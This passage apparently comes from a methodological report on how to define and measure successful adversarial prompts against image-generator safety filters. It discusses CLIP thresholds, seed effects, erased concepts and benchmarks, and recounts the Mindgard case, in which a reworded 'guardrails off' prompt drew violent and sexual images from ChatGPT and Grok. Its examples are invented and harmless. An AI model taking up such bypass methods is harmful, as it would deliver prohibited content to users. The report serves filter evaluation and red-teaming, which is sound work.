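On that reading, 0.26 is a moderate requirement. The training dataset *LAION-5B* (2022), collected from the web, excludes English picture-caption pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. But the scale also depends on the version of CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, reports that the cut-off for keeping the best-matching 30% of pairs in one large collection is 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. A threshold of 0.26 is therefore more lenient than the cut-off for the first version and stricter than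 that for the second. A tester who takes a threshold from a paper should also use the same encoder and scaling.

Even with a suitable threshold, the wrong pictures can score high enough to pass. Hessel and colleagues tested the score on 32,000 photographs, each with its true caption and a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good for grading captions, but a filter test can also depend on one noun, such as whether the picture shows a cat or a rabbit on a cushion. The filter tester's task is probably harder, since there is no second caption to compare and the score has to clear a fixed threshold.

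CLIP itself may be part of the explanation. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) argues that representing each picture as a single vector loses local detail, and that CLIP's training amplifies dominant features at the expense of others. *WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, describes pictures that swapped two subjects' colours but still scored highly because they contained everything named in the prompt.

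The score can also reject prohibited pictures. Take the reference prompt "a cat asleep on a cushion" and these invented scores:

| Returned picture | Similarity to the reference text | Similar at 0.26? | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat asleep on a cushion | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| A rabbit asleep on a cushion | 0.27 | Yes | No |
| A cat walking through snow | 0.20 | No | Yes |

A threshold of 0.28 would exclude the rabbit but still miss the cat in the snow, and a threshold of 0.20 would include all three. No threshold classifies all three correctly, because similarity to the prompt and compliance with the content rule are different properties.

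The choice of threshold can also change how often prompts get past the filter. When Yang and colleagues raised the threshold, the pictures came closer to what the reference prompts asked for, but prompts that had already worked once passed less often on later attempts. They attribute this to the filter being more likely to block pictures closer to the prohibited content. A tester who sets a low threshold may therefore report a higher pass rate with milder pictures.

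A prompt can also count as adversarial in the paper without reaching the threshold. If the search runs out of attempts, it returns the best-scoring prompt it has found, even if that score is below 0.26. The first version of the paper also states the rule backwards at one point, saying that the search continues when the score is above the threshold, but a figure caption and the later version state it correctly.

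Yang and colleagues offer a second similarity function, with a threshold of 0.60, that compares the embeddings of the two prompts and doesn't use the picture. It needs fewer queries to the service, but the resulting pictures were less like the intended ones. It is also a weak test of the third condition, because similar embeddings are only indirect evidence of similar pictures.

A tester can generate the reference pictures from an open model by turning its filter off. Yang and colleagues did this for their final evaluation and compared sets of pictures using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets are more alike. Compared with more than 40,000 real sensitive images, the unfiltered pictures from the reference prompts scored 113.20, those from the adversarial prompts 132.01, and pictures of cats and dogs 299.06. The adversarial prompts clearly produced the right general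 kind of picture. But shuffling the pictures among the prompts would leave the FID unchanged, so it can't show that any particular pair of prompts meets the third condition.

### One prompt, many seeds

The definition leaves out the random seed, which matters most for filters that inspect images. Yang and colleagues found prompts that passed a filter once, then reran them with new seeds. The prompts passed Stable Diffusion's own checker 69.35% of the time, the dog-and-cat filter 59.25% of the time, and the two filters that read only the text 100% of the time.

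Part of the drop is a selection effect. The search keeps a prompt once one of its pictures has passed the filter and scored well enough, so it keeps some prompts because of a lucky seed. Prompts that had passed DALL·E 2's undisclosed filter always passed it again. A filter that checks only the prompt would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that DALL·E 2 had one.

The checker's verdict on the reference prompt can also vary. Rando and colleagues tried a sexually explicit prompt that got past the checker about half the time. If a tester sends a prompt like that twice, there is a one in four chance that the checker blocks the first picture and allows the second. Because the pictures are similar, the prompt then counts as adversarial relative to itself.

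To measure how often a prompt delivers a prohibited picture, a tester has to count the pictures that are both prohibited and pass the checker. Multiplying the prompt's pass rate by the share of its pictures that are prohibited can give the wrong answer. Suppose cats are prohibited, "a pet asleep on a cushion" gives 50 cats and 50 rabbits over 100 seeds, and an image checker blocks 40 of the cats and none of the rabbits. The prompt passes 60% of the time and produces a cat 50% of the time, which multiplies to 30%, but only 10 of the 100 attempts deliver a cat to the user. The product is too high because a good checker blocks prohibited pictures more often than permitted ones.

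### Ordinary wording and intent

Many published adversarial prompts look strange, but the definition also allows ordinary wording, such as "A pet asleep on a cushion", so a tester who looked only for gibberish would miss some of the prompts it covers. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, TextFooler, an older tool that rewrites text with synonyms to fool text classifiers, eventually got past Stable Diffusion's checker for 99.20% of prompts. That figure counts only whether prompts passed the checker, and the pictures were further from the intended ones than those from Yang and colleagues' own method. TextFooler never got past DALL·E 2's filter.

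The standard definition doesn't require intent either. Someone who types "a pet asleep on a cushion" may get a cat even if they would have been happy with a rabbit. By contrast, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts an earlier definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model fail. Under this definition, the input need not be a slightly altered version of another input.

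Gilmer and colleagues criticized well over fifty papers on defending classifiers. Nearly all of these assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible and found no convincing case. For example, an attacker could knock over a stop sign to make self-driving cars miss it, without needing the subtle alterations described in a popular scenario.

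"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" asks researchers to state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, which inputs are allowed, and whether the attacker must start from a given input. In one of its examples, malware writers can change a program however they like, provided that it still works. Adversarial prompts are more like malware than like slightly altered photographs, because the wording can change completely as long as the picture still contains the prohibited content. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how serious a failure is.

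The attacker's goal determines how much similarity matters. Gilmer and colleagues mention an older distinction between spammers who want to get any message through a filter and those who want to get a particular one through. Someone who wants any picture of a cat doesn't care about the cushion, so Yang and colleagues' third condition better fits an attacker who wants the scene in the reference prompt.

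Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked only 63% of the 200 plainly worded prompts in Yang and colleagues' test. Some of the other 37% may not have produced prohibited images, but an attacker would not need an adversarial prompt for any that did.

Leaving intent out of the definition makes sense when measuring a filter, because a prompt produces the same pictures whoever types it and a tester can't infer a stranger's intent from the text alone. Testers instead specify the attacker's goal when they describe the assumed attacker. Intent does matter when a company decides whether to suspend an account, and the number of adversarial prompts in ordinary traffic doesn't show how many users are attackers.

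### A repaired definition

The repaired version keeps the comparison between two prompts but separates the filter's verdict from the content rule and replaces single pictures with probabilities. For a prompt p and a random seed s, let:

B(p) = Pr[F = 1]

β(p) = Pr[F = 0 and H(M(p, s)) = 1]

B(p) is the chance that the filter blocks the prompt or its picture. β(p) is the chance that the user receives a prohibited picture. The tester also chooses a level, θ, for how often a prompt has to work. Then pₐ is adversarial relative to pᵣ at level θ if:

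1. pᵣ plainly asks for content that H prohibits
2. B(pᵣ) > 1 − θ
3. β(pₐ) ≥ θ

If the content rule covers several kinds of content, H here means only the kind that the reference prompt pᵣ asks for. For example, if pᵣ asks for a cat, a dog doesn't count.

The second condition guarantees that the new prompt works better than the reference prompt. A blocked picture can't reach the user, so β(pᵣ) is at most 1 − B(pᵣ), which is less than θ. This means no prompt can be adversarial relative to itself. With θ = 0.1, the filter has to block the reference prompt on more than 90% of seeds. If it blocks the prompt only half the time, the tester should report that the reference prompt itself gets through. A high θ weakens the second condition, so a tester who chooses one should set a separate, higher minimum for B(pᵣ).

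With the word filter for "dog" and "cat" and θ = 0.1, the two definitions compare as follows. The generator's behaviour is invented.

| Reference prompt | New prompt | Picture | Original definition | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat asleep on a cushion" | "a pet asleep on a cushion" | A cat on one seed in ten | Depends on the seed | Adversarial |
| "a cat asleep on a cushion" | "a rabbit asleep on a cushion" | Always a rabbit | Adversarial if "similar" is loose | Not adversarial |
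| "a cat asleep on a cushion" | "a kitten in the snow" | Almost always a cat | Probably not, as the scene differs | Adversarial |
| "a hot dog with mustard" | "a sausage in a bun with mustard" | Always a sausage | Adversarial | Not adversarial |

The kitten example shows the main drawback of the change, which is that the new prompt need not reproduce the scene in the reference prompt. If the attacker wants a particular picture, the tester has to add semantic match as a fourth condition. Otherwise, the tester can report semantic match separately, as the share of delivered prohibited pictures that match the reference prompt.

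An outsider can estimate both probabilities for a commercial service without seeing the blocked picture, because they depend only on refusals and on the pictures that the service returns. But the definition requires a safeguard that blocks requests or pictures. If developers have retrained a generator to forget cats and added no filter, B(pᵣ) is 0 and no prompt can be adversarial, even one that makes the model generate cats again.

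## Other definitions of success and the cases they capture

The standard definition of success requires a filter, a plainly worded prompt that the filter blocks, and a new picture that resembles what the blocked prompt would have produced. Many evaluations lack at least one of these. A retrained generator may have no filter, and someone who types a harmless prompt has no blocked prompt in mind. A company reviewing its own product may not care whether a prohibited picture matches what the user requested. Researchers and companies have therefore defined success in several other ways.

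### A prohibited picture is enough

The loosest alternative requires neither a reference prompt nor a semantic match. An attempt succeeds if the system returns a picture (F = 0) and the picture is prohibited (H = 1). Zhang and colleagues define a targeted attack in roughly this way, as a prompt that gets past the safeguards and makes the model draw a "malicious concept", such as nudity. The picture only has to show the prohibited kind of content, so if cats are forbidden, an attacker who wanted a cat on a cushion and got a cat on a roof has succeeded.

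Their survey also covers untargeted attacks, which slightly alter a harmless prompt so that the picture no longer matches the original prompt. If a typo in "a teapot on a cushion" produces a lamp, the attack has worked, even though the rule forbids neither teapots nor lamps. Success here means that the original and altered prompts produce different pictures, which is the reverse of the standard definition's third condition. Zhang and colleagues treat these attacks as tests of robustness, meaning whether the model draws what the prompt describes, so the attacks' success rates don't measure how well filters work.

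Companies also count prohibited pictures. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reports "safe output", the share of generated images that either complied with its policy or triggered its filters. In the repaired definition's notation, this is 1 minus the average of β(p), the chance that a prompt delivers a prohibited picture. OpenAI calls its test prompts adversarial but doesn't pair them with blocked reference prompts.

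This definition makes sense because a forbidden picture is just as forbidden when it shows the wrong scene. However, it also counts successes that involve no evasion. Suppose a filter misses 200 of 1,000 plain requests for cats and 250 of 1,000 reworded ones, and the generator always draws the cat. The success rate is 25% for reworded requests, but it is already 20% for plain ones. A success rate under this definition is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for plain requests.

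### Erased concepts that come back

If developers have retrained a generator to forget cats, there may be no filter to pass. Zhang and colleagues call such changes internal safeguards, while external safeguards detect or correct a prompt before it reaches the model. Their definition of a targeted attack covers both kinds, but for an internal safeguard its two conditions amount to one, because the only sign that a prompt got past the retraining is a cat in the picture.

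Success then means that the erased concept reappears. Counting every reappearance is too generous, because erasure is often incomplete. In the earlier example, the original model M drew a cat in 90 of 100 pictures for a plain request, and the retrained model M′ still drew one in 12. A reworded prompt that gets 12 cats out of M′ has achieved nothing, since the plain request does equally well. If it gets 60, it has recovered 48 of the 78 lost cats:

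recovery = (r′(pₐ) − r′(pᵣ)) / (r(pᵣ) − r′(pᵣ)) = (0.60 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) ≈ 0.62

Here r is the share of the original model's pictures that contain a cat, and r′ is the same share for the retrained model. The plain request is pᵣ, and the reworded one is pₐ.

It also helps to run the new prompt on the original model. If both models draw a cat half the time for "a pet asleep on a cushion", the retraining had no effect on that prompt. This is a failure if the developers promised a model that can't draw cats, but not if they promised only that the word "cat" would stop working. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing defences do fairly well against prompts that name the forbidden thing and worse against prompts that leave it out, so the narrower promise is probably easier to keep.

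This definition tests only the retraining, not the whole product. If a content rule forbids both cats and dogs but the model was retrained to erase only cats, it can still draw a dog without the erasure having failed. Developers may also erase something that no content rule prohibits, such as a painter's style.

### Innocent prompts and ordinary users

In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) call a prompt "implicitly adversarial" when its text seems safe but the resulting picture is unsafe, and the reason for the failure isn't obvious. They compare this with what OpenAI had called spurious content, such as a picture of real guns in response to a prompt about toys.

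A public competition collected these prompts from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. They could submit any harmful picture they found, along with the strategy the prompt used, a plain description of the harm, its type, and the group of people it targeted. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something. The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, about 1,500 of them with detailed human labels.

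The plain description is in effect a reference prompt that the participant writes afterwards. Someone who submitted "a pet asleep on a cushion" with a picture of a cat would rewrite it as "a cat asleep on a cushion". If the filter blocks the rewrite, the two prompts meet the standard definition, although the competition doesn't require this. Almost any prohibited picture that gets through could qualify in the same way. The standard definition is therefore much stricter than the other definitions only when the tester fixes the reference prompts before seeing any pictures.

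People have to judge whether a prompt looks safe, and they find this harder than judging the picture. Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, with five assigned to each. On items with known answers, they were right about the pictures 92% of the time and about the prompts 82% of the time. If these errors were independent, a single rater would judge both correctly about 75% of the time (0.92 × 0.82). Quaye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on prompts to those ratings being more subjective. For example, some people may recognize slang in a phrase that looks innocent to others.

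People may also write innocent-looking prompts with the aim of producing harmful pictures. *DataPerf* (2022), which presents the competition as part of a wider set of benchmarks, separates benign prompts from "subversive" ones, which users write to get past filters. One of its benign examples, about a secretary in an office, led several models to produce unsafe pictures. The implicitly adversarial category covers both types, so the number of submissions doesn't measure how often people get harmful pictures by accident.

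The competition wasn't designed to estimate rates either. A participant needed only one harmful picture out of 12 and could revise the prompt and try again after a failure. The competition also accepted pictures that promote stereotypes, which Stable Diffusion's original checker didn't screen for.

*ART* (2024) considers only ordinary users. It defines a safe prompt as text without malicious, harmful, illegal or biased information. The paper gives two reasons for studying such prompts: most users mean no harm, and filters have more trouble with harmless text. Instead of volunteers, ART uses one language model to write prompts and a second model that can see the pictures to suggest changes. Detectors then judge both the prompts and the pictures. The reported success rates on three open models are 56.25%, 57.87% and 63.31%.

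An ordinary user's risk is presumably far lower, because ART's search starts with a category of harm, such as violence, and each suggested change is meant to bring the picture closer to that category. To estimate the risk for ordinary users, who don't steer their prompts this way, a tester would need a sample of the prompts those users type.

Relying on detectors also makes the label "safe" less dependable. To build its training data, ART searched a public gallery for 81 keywords related to harm. It dropped any prompt that at least one of three text detectors flagged, then kept the remaining prompts whose pictures at least one of three image detectors flagged. A detector that flags harmful prompts is itself a prompt filter, so "safe" here means "passes three prompt filters", and a cleverly disguised request could qualify. The rule for pictures can instead mislabel harmless pictures as unsafe,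 because a false alarm from one detector is enough.

When an innocent prompt leads to a prohibited picture, blocking the prompt is often a poor remedy. A filter that rejected "a pet asleep on a cushion" would prevent some prohibited pictures of cats, but it would also block everyone who used that prompt to get a picture of a rabbit. Changing the generator or improving the image checker would avoid blocking these acceptable requests.

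### Harmful text in a harmless scene

Recent generators can write paragraphs of legible text into a picture, so a harmless scene can contain harmful text. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) define success for this case in *Reading Between the Pixels*. Let T(x) be the text that a person or a program reads from picture x, and let r be the harmful request. An attempt succeeds if T(x) is a harmful response that fits r and both the prompt and the picture pass any filters the system has. The generator must also compose the text itself rather than just copy it from the prompt.

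Suppose the rule about dogs and cats also forbids written instructions for washing them, and an attacker wants the instructions for a cat. A picture of a noticeboard with those instructions counts as a success. A noticeboard with a vet's opening hours doesn't, because the text is harmless. Instructions for washing a dog break the rule but don't count either, because they don't fit the request. Relevance matters more here than it does for drawings, because an attacker who wants any picture of a cat would accept many results, while one who wants specific instructions can't use the answer to a different question.

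CLIP similarity would be a poor test of this. The three noticeboards look much the same, so their scores against the reference prompt might be close even though only one is a success.

Ying and colleagues tested seven generators with 150 requests from two collections made for testing chatbots. Plain requests succeeded 26.5% of the time on average, ranging from 19% to 34% depending on the model and the collection. Under the standard definition, none of those successes would count, because the filters had let the plain request through. On the same models and collections, the paper's attack averaged 65.57%, about 39 percentage points higher, and reached 91% for one model.

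The 2023 attack by Yang and colleagues averaged 29.4% on this task, only slightly more than plain requests. Ying and colleagues attribute the low score to the attack being designed to produce prohibited scenes, not legible text. That is a fair explanation, and it means that a low score under one definition doesn't show that an attack is weak under another.

GPT-4o judged these results, and its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three human volunteers 92.5% of the time. But text can be harmful in tone and relevant to the request and still be wrong. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with requests for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. It had a bioweapons expert check the pictures for accuracy, who judged a limited number accurate enough to be potentially helpful. Accuracy is a sensible extra condition for instructions, but not for a fraudulent notice,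 which only has to be convincing.

Excluding copied text is more debatable. Someone could type out a forbidden message and have the generator draw it on a poster. This shows nothing about what the generator learned in training, but the poster contains the same message, and a moderation system that reads only text files would miss it. An evaluator worried about how such pictures spread should count these cases too.

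### Conversations and uploaded pictures

For a system like ChatGPT, a natural definition of success is that the chat model doesn't refuse and the user receives a prohibited picture. The second condition matters much more, because the chat model's reply may not match the picture it returns. If cats are prohibited, the model can accept a request for a cat and return an empty cushion, so a test that counted every acceptance as a success would penalise the model for working as intended. The model could also write "I can't draw cats" and return a cat anyway. The evaluator should record refusals because they help explain the results, but should judge success by the picture.

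A longer exchange may contain no single message that counts as an adversarial prompt. "Now add her pet" is harmless by itself, and its meaning depends on the messages before it. It therefore makes more sense to judge the whole conversation and count it as a success if any turn up to an agreed limit returns a prohibited picture. The limit strongly affects the success rate. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of success, the rate would be 2% with a one-turn limit and 18% with a ten-turn limit (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real turns aren't independent, since the chat model's replies depend on earlier messages and users learn from refusals, but evaluators should still report the limit.

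When users can upload images, the output may contain prohibited content that the system didn't add. For example, if a user uploads a photograph of their cat and asks for a blue background, the result contains a cat, so H = 1, but the system added only the background. An evaluator who wants to know what the generator contributes could count only prohibited content that was absent from the upload. That condition is too narrow for some harms, because putting a real person's face on somebody else's nude body can produce a prohibited picture even if both source images were acceptable. The content rule therefore has to cover combinations too.

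### The Mindgard case

In June 2026 the BBC reported a finding by Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In early May, its staff had changed a word or two in a prompt that people were already sharing because ChatGPT responded with eerie pictures. ChatGPT then produced graphic images of violence and sexual abuse, although the prompt didn't ask for either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, calling the prompt a "perfectly innocent-looking instruction".

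Mindgard's own account, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, makes the prompt sound less innocent. The prompt named no subject but told ChatGPT that the guardrails were off. A filter for attempts to disable safeguards would therefore have had something to detect, even though a filter for violent or sexual requests would have found nothing. OpenAI's policies prohibit such attempts, according to IBTimes UK.

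The unaltered prompt is a separate case. It also produced unexpected pictures, many of them highly sexualised, according to The Indian Express, which cites Mindgard. People who tried the prompt out of curiosity are closer to the ordinary users in ART than to attackers.

OpenAI responded that it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt. It also attributed part of the problem to how ChatGPT handled incomplete requests, and said it was working on making ChatGPT ask for the missing information. Mindgard found that slightly reworded prompts still worked, and inferred that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the generator's underlying tendencies. Outsiders can't confirm that inference, though a narrow prompt filter would produce this result.

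The standard definition can't be applied here because there was no blocked reference prompt to compare the new prompt with. A tester could describe one of the pictures plainly, as the Nibbler participants did, and ChatGPT would very likely refuse to draw it, but the pictures varied, so each would need its own description. The repaired definition also has trouble with open-ended prompts, because it considers one kind of content at a time. Suppose such a prompt produces violent pictures on 6% of seeds and sexual ones on another 6%. With θ = 0.1, the prompt isn't adversarial for either kind, although 12% of its pictures are prohibited.

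A filter failure is easier to show. OpenAI's system card from April 2026 describes a monitor that checks every finished picture before the user sees it. If that monitor checked these pictures, it failed to block them, whatever the prompt was. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's guidance rules out extreme gore and depictions of non-consensual sexual activity except in contexts such as science, history, news or art, and no such context seems to apply here. The altered prompt looks like both a bypass and a filter failure, because the testers deliberately worked around the safeguards and the final check didn't stop the result. With the unaltered prompt, the safeguards failed even though nobody was trying to get around them.

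Mindgard also reported that the prompt worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, with more stylised results. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a test in which Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The two accounts are compatible, because a prompt that works only occasionally can fail several times in a row. Mindgard published example pictures but no success rate, so readers can't tell how many attempts a fair test would need.

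Grok's content rule may differ too. According to Axios, SpaceXAI warns users in its terms of service that some features and suggestive prompts may lead to sexual situations or violence. SpaceXAI could allow a picture that OpenAI prohibits, and a tester who applies each company's own rule would then count that picture as a success against ChatGPT but not against Grok.

### Six outcomes compared

The following outcomes are invented. The rule forbids pictures of dogs and cats, and written instructions for washing them. The word filter blocks "dog" and "cat". The tester chose the reference prompts in advance. A single prompt counts as a one-turn conversation. The chat definition ignores prohibited content already in an upload. A dash means the definition doesn't apply.

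| Outcome | Standard | Prohibited picture | Erased concept | Innocent prompt | Harmful text | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a pet asleep on a cushion" passes the word filter and gives a cat | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| "surprise me", with no reference prompt, gives a dog | No | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| The filter is offline, and "a cat asleep on a cushion" gives a cat | No | Yes | – | No | – | Yes |
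| A model retrained to forget cats, with no filter, draws one for "a pet asleep on a cushion" | No | Yes | Yes, if this happens more often than with a plain request | Yes | – | Yes |
| "a vet's noticeboard" gives the cat-washing instructions that the tester wanted | Probably | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user uploads a photograph of a cat and gets it back with a blue background | No | Yes | – | No, the upload shows a cat | – | No |

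If success requires only a prohibited picture, all six cases count. This definition suits a company that wants to know what its users may see, but it is poor for comparing attacks because the offline filter and the blue background involve no evasion. The standard definition is better for comparing ways around a particular filter, provided that the tester fixes the reference prompts in advance and checks them against the content rule. Under that definition, the noticeboard probably counts because the pictures would look alike. A noticeboard with opening hours might pass the same test, so somebody has to read the text if the concern is written instructions or fraud.

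Developers who have retrained a model need the erased-concept definition and results for plain requests on both the old and the new model. Testers of a chat product should judge whole conversations and report the turn limit and how uploads are handled. A school choosing a drawing tool for its pupils would care most about innocent prompts and learn more from a sample of what pupils type than from a search for failures.

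## Choosing the prohibited content and the reference prompts

All of these definitions rely on the content rule, H. A ban on dogs and cats can be stated in one line, but for a real product, the tester needs a source for the rule and plainly worded requests that test it.

### Where the rule comes from

The provider's own policy is the most obvious source for defining prohibited content, because it describes what the filter is supposed to stop. If the policy allows gore in medical illustrations, the filter hasn't failed when it lets such an image through. But relying on the policy lets the company being tested set the standard, so it could reduce its violation count by loosening the policy, even if the model's images stayed the same.

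The law is independent of the provider and applies equally to competitors in the same country. But whether a picture is legal often depends on facts it doesn't show. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime in the UK since 6 February 2026. One picture can therefore be legal and an identical one illegal, depending on whether the person shown consented. A tester who uses the law as H has to fix such facts in advance, for example by stipulating that nobody in the test has consented.

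Researchers can also write their own categories, which lets them apply the same rule to every system. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025), a benchmark for testing image generators, bases its categories on the policies of seven platforms and companies: DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Microsoft, Google and Meta. It has six categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity), divided into 14 subcategories. The seven documents differ in type. For example, Midjourney's is a set of rules for users, and Meta's is the model card of a classifier that checks conversations with chatbots.

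A rule assembled this way can be stricter than the policies it is based on. The benchmark's category for bloody content includes medical and anatomical pictures, and its category for political figures includes any picture of a political leader, even an official portrait. The benchmark also has no separate category for hate or harassment, although OpenAI prohibited both for DALL·E 2. It could therefore penalize a filter for allowing an anatomical drawing that the provider permits, and might not count a hateful cartoon as a failure.

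For an audit of one product, the provider's policy is probably the best definition of prohibited content, with the law as a second rule where the two differ. A comparison between products needs shared categories, limited to content that all the providers prohibit.

### When the rule changes and the filter doesn't

From 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two more kinds of AI system. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes the first as systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The second is systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. If a provider leaves its filter unchanged, F gives the same verdicts on 2 December as on 1 December, but a tester who takes H from EU law may get a different result because H may have changed.

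Suppose a content rule prohibits pictures of dogs and cats, and from 2 December also prohibits rabbits. Over 100 seeds, the prompt "a pet asleep on a cushion" produces 30 cats, 50 rabbits and 20 hamsters, and the filter lets them all through. The chance that this prompt delivers a prohibited picture rises from 30% to 80% on 2 December, although the filter, generator and seeds are the same. If the provider's own policy had already prohibited all three animals, a tester who used that policy would find 80% both before and after the change. A report therefore needs to give the date and version of both the content rule and the model.

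The EU ban applies to systems, so a tester can't treat it as just a list of prohibited pictures. According to Lewis Silkin, it applies to providers only where producing such pictures is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement adds that providers may not place these systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards. One prohibited picture is therefore weak evidence that a system falls under the ban. Measuring how often the same prompt produces such pictures with the safeguards on would give better evidence.

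The ban also affects how edits to uploaded pictures are classified. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, altering existing material doesn't count as "manipulation" if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Changing only the background, as in the example of the uploaded cat, would therefore not count. A tester who used the provider's policy as H might have to classify the same edit differently.

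### Content that testers may not lawfully generate

Some content is illegal to make even in a test. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, is already illegal. A tester whose prompt succeeded could therefore be committing a crime. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are either legally blocked from testing whether their models can produce this material or face significant legal risk if they try. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

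Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and lets the Secretary of State create, through regulations, a defence for authorised testers. It covers investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, and testing whether a tool can make such material, whatever its purpose. The listed offences include those for indecent images of children, extreme pornography, and creating or requesting intimate images of adults without consent.

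Before anyone can test under section 111, Parliament has to approve the regulations and the Secretary of State has to authorise the tester, possibly with conditions and a fee. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A university researcher without authorisation gets no protection from this section, and even an authorised tester has a defence only to the listed UK offences. In the EU, the position may vary between countries, because the new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material allows for a "without right" defence under national law.

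Researchers without authorisation who control the system may still be able to run the prompt filter with no generator attached, so that no images are produced. This measures how often prompts pass the filter but can't establish a bypass. It isn't possible with a closed service, where any prompt the filter misses might produce an illegal image. Even when no images are produced, testers should take legal advice on the prompts.

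They can also test the same type of filter on a harmless subject, as Yang and colleagues did with dogs and cats. That shows how the design handles reworded prompts, but not how well the provider trained or tuned the filter for the illegal category. If nobody has lawfully tested that category on the finished system, the report should mark it "not tested", because a zero would suggest that the tester had looked for failures and found none.

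### Finding prompts that plainly ask for it

Once the rule is fixed, the tester needs reference prompts, which should request prohibited content plainly and produce it when no filter intervenes. One source is prompts that people have already written. The I2P dataset contains 4,703 of these from Lexica, a public gallery of AI images, in seven categories of harm. Such prompts can be vague, in which case they may produce a prohibited image only with some random seeds.

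For T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts. They took the prompts on pornography, violence and disturbing content from existing datasets. For copyright, they gave a language model pictures of logos and cartoon characters and had it write matching prompts. For illegal activities, the model generated typical visual elements, such as objects and settings, and combined them at random.

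They then had a language model rewrite each prompt to make its subject clear. They removed prompts that were too similar to others, so that different wordings of one request would not count as separate tests. The language model also assigned the prompts to subcategories, and people checked the assignments.

The prompts then went through what the paper calls validity filtering. Two open models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, each generated images from every prompt with two seeds, and human reviewers discarded prompts whose images lacked the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts, about 53% of the original collection. This step checks each reference prompt against the content rule without using a safety filter, so it excludes prompts like "a hot dog with mustard" that a word filter blocks by mistake.

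Zhang and colleagues compared datasets by running each one's prompts for pornographic, violent, disturbing and illegal content on eight open models, with one picture per prompt. Automated detectors flagged 74.1% of the pictures from their own prompts, 32.0% of those from I2P, and between 45.5% and 55.1% of those from each of four other datasets.

The comparison somewhat favours the new benchmark. Its eight models include Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and it reused one of the seeds from the validity filtering. For those two models, it probably counts some of the same pictures that were used to choose which prompts to keep. Without the two models, the averages are about 0.730 and 0.335, so the overlap explains very little of the gap.

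A higher share makes for better reference prompts, but I2P isn't worse for every purpose. Someone measuring how often users' prompts lead to prohibited pictures needs to keep the prompts that usually give harmless ones. The rewriting also has the drawback of making the prohibited subject explicit, which probably makes the prompts easier for a text filter to catch than the ones people type.

A prompt that works on one generator may not work on another. Without a filter, 97.6% of the explicit prompts produced at least one pornographic picture in two attempts on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but only 20.8% did on PixArt, another open model. Zhang and colleagues infer that PixArt's developers trained it to avoid such content. Such training also affected the dataset's labels, because Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures for explicit prompts, and the researchers therefore labeled some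 prompts as both explicit and borderline pornography. Where possible, testers should repeat the validity check on the generator they are testing, with its filter off.

### How often unmodified prompts get through

Zhang and colleagues also attached several filters to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and ran the benchmark's prompts unchanged, without any attack. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its two pictures got through and a judge found the intended content in it. The figures below give the share of prompts, rather than pictures, that succeeded.

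| Filter | Average of 14 subcategories | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 62.7% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% |
| Q16, a broader image classifier | 51.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 72.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.3% |

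The paper gives the text classifier's average as 17.0%, but its 14 subcategory figures average 24.7%. The other averages match their rows.

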